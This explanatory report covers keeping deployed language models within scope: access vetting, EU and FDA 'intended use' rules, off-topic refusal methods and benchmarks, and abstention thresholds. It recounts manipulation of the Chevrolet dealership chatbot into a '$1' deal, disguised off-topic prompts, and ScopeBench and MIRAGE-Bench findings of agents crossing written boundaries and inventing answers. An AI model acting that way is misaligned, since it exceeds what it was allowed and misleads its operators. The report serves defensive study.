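The table follows OpenAI's list of safeguards. The exception for GPT-6 Astra lets a Blue user get fewer refusals inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. OpenAI requires more vetting of users before it relaxes refusals on models with stronger hacking abilities.

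Vetting establishes who a customer is, but an approved employee can still misuse the tool, or an intruder can steal the account. After OpenAI delayed Astra and released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days later, The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* raised a concern about how the company chooses users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers how capable a model is but not who may use it. OpenAI makes that decision through a separate process, which outsiders have less opportunity to examine.

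OpenAI has also restored advance approval for parts of its ordinary service. Under the November 2026 policies, customers need approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and intermediaries need it to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Simply building an OpenAI model into an ordinary application does not require approval. OpenAI probably requires it of intermediaries partly because it might otherwise see only their accounts and not the customers behind them. OpenAI can also make exceptions to its prohibitions for a particular partner, use and set of conditions, much as its reviewers did in 2020.

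### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives some of these limits legal force. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. Although the hypothetical appliance maker built its assistant on someone else's model, it is both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

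Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all count towards this. If a provider advertises a chatbot for choosing job candidates, that use is therefore part of its intended purpose even if the manual excludes it. The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they assess risks.

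The Act's main human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, grade exams, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits, but not systems that answer questions about dishwashers.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

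Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, which comes close to requiring them to check for a shift in the mix of inputs. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

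Article 25 deals with deployers who change a system's purpose. Suppose a firm buys a general office chatbot and adapts it to rank job applicants. The firm has made the system high-risk, so it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties on testing, documentation and design. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception gives developers a legal reason to write explicit exclusions.

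Most uses outside an intended context would not trigger Article 25. If the appliance maker's staff let the assistant decide refund claims, they would break the maker's own scope statement, but the system would not become high-risk, because appliance refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses.

These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers first set August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. National authorities will then be able to demand documents and logs. Under Article 99, providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms,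 the limit is the lower of the two.

### The FDA's "intended use"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long used a similar concept. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the label, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the device's design and the circumstances in which the company sells it.

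In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it specifies a particular camera. To market the program for another disease, the manufacturer would need new evidence and usually a new submission to the FDA, although an approved change-control plan can cover certain modifications in advance. Selling a device for an unauthorised use can lead to a warning letter, seizure of the product or a court order.

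A doctor may still use the program on a patient outside that description. Under section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Congress left such judgements to the medical profession, and patients often differ from the people in the manufacturer's study. The doctor remains answerable under malpractice law and the hospital's rules. Since 2021, the regulation has made clear that a manufacturer's knowledge of such use doesn't by itself create a new intended use.

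The FDA's limit is relatively easy to enforce because it applies largely to what the manufacturer claims, and advertisements are public. It protects much less against a hospital that uses the program on unsuitable patients. A European deployer of a high-risk system will have less freedom, because Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions.

### Withdrawal, monitoring and scale

Developers' own sanctions all depend on the ability to cut a customer off. In 2020, OpenAI gave this ability as a reason for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing its weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. A developer can close an account on a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A licence can still bind whoever downloads them, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and go to court, and the copy would keep running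 in the meantime. CLIP's model card set strict limits, but it had this weakness because the model's weights were public.

The power to withdraw a model also creates risks for honest deployers. If the developer mistakenly suspends the appliance maker's account, the assistant stops working until an appeal succeeds. The developer may also replace the model. In March 2023, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that it would not update, but guaranteed support only until 1 June. A deployer that had tested that version would have had to repeat its tests on the next one, possibly within three months.

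Monitoring works best when misuse leaves a pattern in the traffic, such as repeated requests across many accounts. A single clinic that skips human review would leave no such pattern. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI discovered a coordinated campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning as training material. The operators spread their requests over thousands of accounts, which OpenAI eventually suspended or restricted. The repeated requests exposed the campaign, but it had begun at low volume weeks before OpenAI stopped it.

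In an advance review, reviewers can ask about the clinic's procedures, but the work grows with every application and every change to one. If 20,000 deployers had one application each and each review took an hour, one round would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten reviewers. If every deployer changed its prompt monthly and OpenAI reviewed each change, it would need about 120 reviewers. A large company could afford ten, and perhaps 120, but deployers would have to wait for approval each time they corrected a mistake. It makes more sense to reserve such review for uses where an undetected breach would be especially harmful, as Microsoft does with face recognition.

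### What broad access reveals

One argument for giving more people access sooner is that developers learn from how they use the model. In a 2022 account of its experience with language model safety and misuse, OpenAI wrote that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and real use exposed limitations in its existing tests.

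The appliance maker's problem fits this argument, because a reviewer could have read its application, watched the video and approved every safeguard without learning how many real questions would be about discontinued machines.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it earns money from broader access. Its evidence also comes from a period when it still reviewed applications before they went live. That evidence therefore supports putting models into real use, but it does not show that OpenAI had to abandon advance review to learn from them.

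## Making a language model refuse requests outside its task

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, which had a chat assistant labelled "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the assistant was, he asked it for a Python script, and it wrote one, Futurism reported. The Autopian described screenshots in which the assistant helped with code for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

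White's screenshots spread, and other visitors began testing the assistant. One of them manipulated it into agreeing with any statement, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*. That visitor offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the assistant called this "a legally binding offer". The assistant came from Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, learned of the problem on the Sunday from an automated alert about unusual traffic. A single request like White's would probably not have set off that alert.

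According to Gizmodo, Fullpath replied that most of its chatbots had no such problems and that users had tried hard to provoke this one. That defence fits the $1 car better than the Python script, which White got just by asking. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, wrote that the product handled thousands of chats a day, so even a rare fault would come up often.

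To keep a language model from answering requests outside its task, a deployer can write the limits into the system prompt, filter requests before they reach the model, train the model to refuse, or change how the model internally represents off-task requests. The deployer can also remove the tools and data that other tasks would need.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest method is to state the model's task in the system prompt, which the deployer's software places before every conversation. A minimal prompt names the task and gives a fixed sentence for refusing everything else. The prompts that Lei and colleagues wrote for *OffTopicEval* are more detailed. Each describes the assistant's role, lists allowed and forbidden behaviour, supplies a fallback reply and sample refusals, and adds rules for resisting attempts to override the prompt.

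A deployer can use a system prompt with almost any model and change it in minutes. But no separate program enforces it. The model has to weigh the deployer's instructions against the user's message, and a cleverly worded message can lead it to follow the user instead.

*OffTopicEval* measures how often this happens. Lei and colleagues wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and tested 20 open-weight models in each role. They gave each assistant 50 in-task questions, checked by three people, and 3,351 direct off-topic questions from a multiple-choice general knowledge exam. They then had a language model rewrite the off-topic questions to look like part of the assistant's work while still asking for the same thing.

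The score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts and the share of off-topic questions that it refuses. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, accepted 99.32% of in-scope questions. It refused 80.42% of the direct off-topic questions and 35.82% of the disguised ones, an average of 58.12%. Its score is therefore

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

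An ordinary average of 99.32 and 58.12 would be 78.72. The harmonic mean is lower because it falls closer to the lower number. An assistant that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0.

| Model (English, %) | Score | In-scope accepted | Direct off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
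| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.33 | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.93 | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |

The two best models, both with private weights, kept to their task almost perfectly in this test. The cheaper models a company might choose for a support chat did much worse. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all off-topic questions but also turned away more than a third of the legitimate ones, while Llama 3.3 answered nearly every disguised question. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the models companies deploy now.

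The direct questions are also easy to recognise, because hardly anyone asks a bank's assistant a physics exam question. The invented appliance maker's hard cases are much closer to the boundary, such as a question about cleaning a filter (allowed) and one about replacing a heating element (forbidden). A model could score 97 on *OffTopicEval* and still confuse two such questions.

Once a model has answered one disguised off-topic question, it can also become less likely to refuse others later in the conversation. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that a model had already answered as a human-resources assistant and followed them with new off-topic questions. Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of direct off-topic questions when they came first, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all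 direct questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

### Adding text after the user's message

Lei and colleagues suspected that a long or misleading message weakens the influence of the earlier system prompt, so they tried adding a short instruction after the message. In one version, they told the model to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt. In another, they told it to restate the request in its simplest form and respond to that, which removes much of the wording that disguised the request.

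The first version raised Llama 3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0. The model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and its score rose from 89.0 to 91.9 with the first version and to 92.2 with the second.

The same reminder made other models worse. With it, Gemma 3 27B accepted only 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57%, down from 97%. Mistral 24B improved in English, but in Hindi it accepted only 19% of in-scope questions. A deployer should test a reminder like this on its own model, in every language its customers use, with both in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

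### A separate filter

A guardrail checks a request before the main model answers it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, describes how to build one before a product has real users. The developers first define what counts as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages. They then use a large language model to generate pairs of system prompts and user messages, some on-topic and some off-topic. Finally, they train a small classifier on these pairs to estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for a given prompt. The deployer decides how high that probability must be for the guardrail to refuse the request.

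The classifier takes the system prompt as an input, so one classifier can serve many assistants. It processes a message in about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics processor, and developers can retrain it without changing the main model.

The better of the two classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99 on 17,201 invented pairs that the developers had held back. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged messages that are off-topic, and recall, the share of off-topic messages that the classifier flags. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions reached 0.95.

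Real messages have proved much harder. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter at JPMorgan Chase for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on 250 real harmless queries and 250 invented off-topic ones. To make the invented queries realistic, they had one language model write them while another tried to tell them from real ones. They then used the second model's explanations to improve the first model's instructions.

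Their test set contained only real queries that people had labelled, 154 on topic and 46 off topic. They report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic queries, so the smaller group counts as much as the larger. The best filter scored 0.66, while GPT-5.2, a large model prompted to do the same job, scored 0.45.

A filter that let everything through would get 154 of 200 queries right, an accuracy of 0.77. Its F1 would be 0.87 for on-topic queries and 0 for off-topic ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.44. Lakara and colleagues report the same figures for Gemma 3 1B before training, so the untrained model probably let everything, or nearly everything, through. The trained filter's accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.76. Together with its macro F1, this implies that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones.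 By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 caught about 2 and wrongly blocked about 12.

These estimates are rough because they rest on only 46 off-topic queries. If the filter caught 22, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 34% to 62%. GPT-5.2 might also have done better with a prompt written by someone who knew the product. The researchers had another language model write the prompt to keep the comparison fair. The Singapore and JPMorgan results also come from different products, classifiers and amounts of training data. Still, a deployer with a score of 0.99 on invented questions should expect a lower score after launch, because invented off-topic questions are often obvious, while a bank's customer may ask about a related product without realising that the chatbot doesn't cover it.

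### Training the model on accepted and refused requests

A developer can change the model itself instead of adding a filter. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests the model should accept, each with a good answer, and requests it should refuse, each with the same short refusal. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make these replies more likely. The developer usually trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which needs far fewer computing resources than full training.

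A variant called direct preference optimisation gives the model two replies to each request, a real answer and a refusal. It trains the model to favour the answer when the request is allowed and the refusal when the request is outside the task.

The developer cannot include examples of every request a user might make, so the model has to learn from the examples it gets to refuse everything outside the task. If all the refused examples are about mathematics, it may learn to refuse only mathematics.

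### Changing the internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which the next layer processes. In 2024, Zou and colleagues devised circuit breakers, a method that disrupts these representations when a request is dangerous. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) applied the method to requests that are merely off-task.

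The method compares the model before and after training. Write rep(x) for the original model's representation of a request x, and rep′(x) for the updated model's. Training tries to make two quantities, called losses, as small as possible. The loss for an accepted request xₐ is the squared distance between the old and new representations:

Lₐ = ‖rep(xₐ) − rep′(xₐ)‖²

This keeps the model's treatment of allowed requests as it was. The loss for a refused request xᵣ depends on the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations:

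Lᵣ = max(0, cos(rep(xᵣ), rep′(xᵣ)))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If training has turned the representation of a request for a poem by 60 degrees, the cosine and the loss are both 0.5. At 90 degrees the loss reaches 0, and turning the representation further does not lower it. The total loss is αLₐ + βLᵣ, where the weights α and β change during training.

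When the model's representation of a request outside its task is at right angles to the old one, the model produces broken text instead of a sensible answer. Training doesn't teach it to write a polite refusal, so a deployer would need software that recognises the broken text and shows the customer something better.

### Comparing the methods

Yunis and colleagues at IBM Research appear to have made the first systematic comparison of ways to restrict a model to its task. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. Their data came mainly from a public collection of language tasks, which they sorted into categories such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and question answering. They usually trained on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse. They then measured how often a model refused allowed requests, requests of the kinds it was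 trained to refuse, and requests of kinds absent from its training.

They also tested a probe, a small classifier that works like a guardrail but uses the main model's internal representations to decide whether to accept the request. They kept the system prompt in place for all the other methods, including the probe.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the model to accept requests from six categories, including summarisation and dialogue, and to refuse requests from two, mathematics problems and program execution. In a second experiment, they swapped the two groups. Both times, they tested the model on question answering and general requests, neither of which appeared in training.

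| Method (Mistral 7B, %) | False refusals, 2 refused categories | New kinds refused, 2 refused categories | False refusals, 6 refused categories | New kinds refused, 6 refused categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
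| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

With the system prompt alone, models refused only 70% and 33% of the requests that the trained models had learned to refuse, while models trained with any of the methods refused at least 95%. Fine-tuning almost eliminated false refusals and improved the answers to allowed requests, but the fine-tuned models failed to refuse many new kinds of off-task request. Circuit breakers stopped far more of these, but they are designed to leave the treatment of allowed requests unchanged, so the false refusals caused by the system prompt remained.

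Fine-tuned models refused more of the new kinds of requests when the refused examples in their training data came from six categories instead of two. The two experiments also differed in which tasks were allowed, so this comparison alone proves little, but Yunis and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of refused categories directly. Fine-tuning gave the best results when the refused examples were diverse, while circuit breakers did relatively better with few categories. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

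Circuit breakers resisted adversarial prompts better, probably because they change the representations throughout the request, whereas fine-tuning mostly changes those near the end and leaves more for an attacker to exploit. But circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small differences in the number of training steps could change the results greatly. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe unless the refused examples lack variety.

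The models were small even for 2024, and the sharply separated task categories only loosely resemble a company's real boundary. Probes and circuit breakers also require access to the model's internals, which a deployer lacks if it only sends text to a developer's hosted model. In that position, the appliance maker could still use a system prompt, its own guardrail and, if the developer offers it, fine-tuning. It could use its scope statement to write varied examples of requests to refuse, including some that come close to an allowed task. The JPMorgan study suggests that this effort is worthwhile. Its trained filter had a macro F1 of 0.66 when the invented queries were repeatedly improved, and 0.45 when the same number were written in a single pass.

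### Removing tools and data access

All the methods so far depend on a model recognising that a request is off-task. A deployer can avoid this for some requests by not giving the assistant the means to carry them out. For example, the appliance maker's scope statement forbids the assistant to decide refund claims. If the assistant's account in the payment system has no right to issue refunds, the system will reject any refund command the assistant sends. This check runs in ordinary software that doesn't take the conversation as input, so a customer's arguments can't affect it.

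If the assistant can retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders from a database, it cannot reveal other customers' orders from that database.

This method is reliable only if the permissions are narrow. If the account can change the parts database as well as read it, the model is again deciding whether to change it, and a general tool such as a command line has thousands of uses. Narrow permissions also make the assistant somewhat less useful. If it can't change an order, it has to send a customer whose delivery address is wrong to an employee.

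Restricting an assistant's permissions does not control what it writes. The Chevrolet assistant could endorse a $1 sale even if it had no power to sell a car. Lei and colleagues point to Air Canada, whose chatbot exposed the airline to liability. To block promises of money, the appliance maker would therefore need to filter the assistant's replies as well as restrict its account. Removing tools would not stop the assistant from writing a poem or a Python script, because the model needs no tools to write either.

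### Agents under pressure to finish

An agent uses tools to carry out a job in many steps, so its limits cover what it may do along the way as well as which jobs it accepts. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company dreadnode, tested what agents do when they cannot finish a job without breaking such a limit. The researchers gave eight models 30 simulated security tests of websites, in which a client wants the agent to confirm a suspected flaw. They ran each test several times without restrictions, to see whether the model was capable of it, and several times with a written boundary. The agent could get the required answer only by crossing the boundary, so the right course was to stop, and any agent that delivered the answer had broken the rule.

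Agents delivered a forbidden answer in 227 of the 1,440 restricted runs. A second language model read the action logs of the remaining runs and found another 331 violations, bringing the total to 39% of runs. In 46 of these 331 cases, the agent obtained the answer through a forbidden action but never submitted it. Some agents recognised that they had taken a forbidden action and spent their remaining turns looking for a permitted route. A deployer needs to check agents' actions as well as their answers, because checking only the answers would have missed all 331 of these violations.

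Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the boundary in 70.0% of runs, compared with only 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus also completed more of the tests when unrestricted (81.1% against 71.1%), so greater capability did not necessarily mean less restraint. Trinity Large Thinking stayed within the boundary most often, in 86.7% of runs, but could complete only 12.2% of the unrestricted tests. It may often have stayed within the boundary because it did not get far enough in the task to cross it.

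Caldwell and colleagues also compared a casual statement of the boundary with a formal one with separate headings for what was in and out of scope. Across all models, the formal version made no significant difference. They conclude that a deployer should state the scope clearly but not rely on formal wording in place of technical containment and monitoring.

The violation rates probably overstate how often violations would occur in ordinary work. The model that read the logs flagged too many runs. An expert who checked 50 of the flagged runs agreed with only 36, and correcting for this raises the scores to 77.4% for Opus 4.8 and 38.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Most real jobs also have a permitted way to finish. The agents may have recognised the tests as exercises, which could have made them more or less careful. With 30 tests from one field, the exact ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap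 between Opus and Sonnet is too large to attribute to chance.

Agents can also leave their task by answering a colleague's question. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave agents reasonable questions that the agents lacked the information to answer. In one case, an agent had to ask an employee to approve deleting some files. When the employee replied with a question, the agent invented an estimate of "1-2 weeks". The models tested in full, all from 2024 and 2025, made up an answer in 32% to 50% of such cases. Refusing would have been little better, since the agent needed to say that it didn't know and ask the person who had given it the job.

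### Weighing false refusals against leaks

A filter can fail by refusing a legitimate request (a false refusal) or by letting an off-task one through (a leak). Making the filter stricter reduces leaks but increases false refusals. Most customers ask about what the company sells, so even a small rate of false refusals can affect many people.

Suppose 40 of the appliance maker's 2,000 daily requests are unrelated to its machines, and the company can choose between two settings.

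| Per day (invented) | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Off-task requests refused | 24 of 40 (60%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Leaks | 16 | 2 |
| In-scope requests accepted | 1,940 of 1,960 (99%) | 1,862 of 1,960 (95%) |
| False refusals | 20 | 98 |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 74.7 | 95.0 |

The strict setting does far better than the lenient one on a score like that of *OffTopicEval*, but it makes 100 mistakes a day while the lenient one makes 36. The score gives equal weight to the rates for in-scope and off-task requests, but the maker gets 49 in-scope requests for every off-task one. Each day, the strict setting prevents 14 more leaks than the lenient one but turns away 78 more customers.

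Whether that is worthwhile depends on which requests get through. If the 14 requests are for Python scripts and homework, the maker loses a few cents of computing and risks some embarrassing screenshots. If they are attempts to get the model to promise a refund, each could cost the maker the price of a washing machine. The maker can use a strict filter for promises of money and a lenient one for harmless chatter.

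Combining methods doesn't remove the trade-off between blocking off-task requests and allowing legitimate ones. If the model answers 20% of off-task requests and a guardrail misses 10%, together they would let through 2%, provided their errors are unrelated. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. Combining methods also increases false refusals. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests and the guardrail wrongly blocks 3%, together they turn away almost 4%.

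Some false refusals are also much worse than others. A customer asking how long to roast a chicken can look it up elsewhere, but one whose dryer smells of burning needs to know immediately to switch it off. For messages like the second, the maker should accept many leaks to avoid a single false refusal.

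## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing them over

Some questions fall within the hypothetical appliance assistant's task but are unlike anything in its training or test data. The assistant should abstain on these questions, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a simpler fallback. To do this, the deployer needs a check that runs before or alongside the model and flags cases the model is likely to get wrong.

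### Three kinds of check

Engineers can set fixed limits in advance, such as the area where a car may drive itself, its maximum speed or the minimum brightness of a photograph. Ordinary software enforces these limits, and a tester can check that it does. The appliance maker could require the model number in a question to appear in its catalogue.

Software can also measure how far an input is from the training data. It typically converts the input into a list of numbers, compares this with the lists for the training examples, and flags the input if it is far from all of them. This can catch unusual inputs that nobody thought to write a rule for, but someone has to choose the distance at which an input is flagged.

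The third kind of check uses signals from the model itself. A model that chooses between options usually gives each one a probability, and the highest of these is used as its confidence. Reading this number takes almost no computation, but a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined all three kinds of monitor in a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. Another measured four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and flagged values that were extreme compared with the training images. The third compared the model's internal features with those it had produced when it was right.

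On 2,212 simulated images, the model alone was wrong 20.2% of the time. The following percentages are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model wrong, among rejected images | Model wrong, among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Fixed limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
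| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. They rejected 40.8% of all images, and the model was right about most of these (31.1% of all images). Rejecting the same number at random would have removed errors on about 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Only the check on internal features did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

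The results were very different when the researchers degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of internal features, which had been best at finding errors on ordinary images, rejected only 13.2% of the noisy ones, so it missed most of the errors. The monitor of image properties rejected every noisy image. In moderate fog, it rejected 78.6% of images, though the model was right on about three quarters of those. It reliably detected unusual images but couldn't separate the ones the model would get wrong from the ones it would get right.

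A fixed limit can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. The deployer has no evidence that the model works outside the limit, and may prefer not to rely on the model there.

### A detector's effect on one day's requests

Suppose 5% of the appliance maker's 2,000 daily requests are unlike anything in its tests. A detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests.

| Per day (invented) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
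|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar requests | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Fewer than half of the 185 flagged requests are really unfamiliar. The detector rarely flags a familiar request by mistake, but familiar requests are 19 times as common as unfamiliar ones. It also misses 10 unfamiliar requests, which the model answers as usual.

If the share of unfamiliar requests rises to 15%, the same detector flags 355 requests a day (270 unfamiliar and 85 familiar) and misses 30 unfamiliar ones, three times as many as before. The maker would need almost twice as many employees to answer the flagged requests.

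### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The deployer chooses a threshold t, and the system answers when the model's confidence is at least t and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of all requests that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

The appliance maker's test set had 4,000 questions, and the assistant answered 270 of them wrongly. Suppose the maker now records a confidence score for each answer.

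| Threshold (invented) | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 270 | 100% | 6.75% |
| 0.60 | 3,600 | 144 | 90% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 3,000 | 60 | 75% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 16 | 40% | 1% |

A maker that tolerates 2% wrong answers would choose 0.80. If real requests resembled the test set, the assistant would answer 1,500 of the 2,000 daily requests, 30 of them wrongly, and pass 500 to employees. Without a threshold, it would give 135 wrong answers. If an employee needs six minutes per request, avoiding those 105 errors takes 50 hours of work a day, or nearly half an hour per error. That may be worthwhile for questions about electrical faults but not for questions about cleaning a filter, so the maker might set a different threshold for each line of its scope statement.

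The maker should choose the threshold using questions the model has not seen in training, then measure the risk on a second set of such questions. Otherwise it may choose a threshold that works well only on one sample. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, followed this procedure with a target risk of 5%. They tested several decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option without writing any text.

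One of these models, Jev, sorted requests into 150 categories. With its held-out threshold, it accepted 93% of its decisions and was wrong on 4.9% of those. On simulated office work, such as deciding what to do with an invoice, it accepted only 17% and was wrong on 5.8% of those, slightly more than the target. Rafe and Das also tried a stricter rule that gives 90% confidence that the risk is no more than 5%. Jev then accepted only 52.8% of its decisions on the sorting task and 8.3% on the office work.

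On some tasks, no confidence threshold is much use. Rafe and Das also gave the models four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. Even when a decision model accepted only the 10% of answers it was most confident about, at least 20% of those were wrong. A deployer should therefore plot the curve for its own task before planning around a threshold.

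### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of using held-out cases to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the appliance maker wants a 90% guarantee when the assistant suggests a spare part, and has 99 held-out questions with known answers. For each question, it computes

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right part

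It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. In general, for n questions and a permitted error rate a, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose this score is 0.8. For a new question, the assistant keeps every part the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If exactly one part remains, the assistant suggests it. Otherwise, an employee chooses. On average, the parts kept will include the right one for at least 90% of all questions, but this guarantee doesn't apply separately to the questions that leave only one part.

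The method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it assumes that the held-out and new questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the sets contain the right part for 92% of questions about current machines and 52% of questions about discontinued ones. The average is 90% with the test mix of 95% and 5%, but only 80% with the real mix of 70% and 30%. Rafe and Das's stricter rule relies on the same assumption, so either guarantee may fail when inputs become unfamiliar.

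### Tests with out-of-scope requests

Recent studies of dialogue systems have tested these ideas on out-of-scope requests. These systems often start by assigning each message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance. A classifier without a "none of these" option has to assign an intent even to messages that fit none.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, added a second step to a classifier that was already handling tens of thousands of interactions a day. The router measures a new message's distance from the training data by how poorly the training examples can reconstruct the message's numerical representation. The system uses the classifier's choice unless this distance exceeds a threshold, in which case a larger language model receives the classifier's three most likely intents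 and either picks one or declares the message out of scope. The system can then give a standard reply or pass the conversation to a person.

The researchers trained the larger model without any real out-of-scope examples. They gave it ordinary messages, each with three wrong intents to choose from and "out of scope" as the correct answer.

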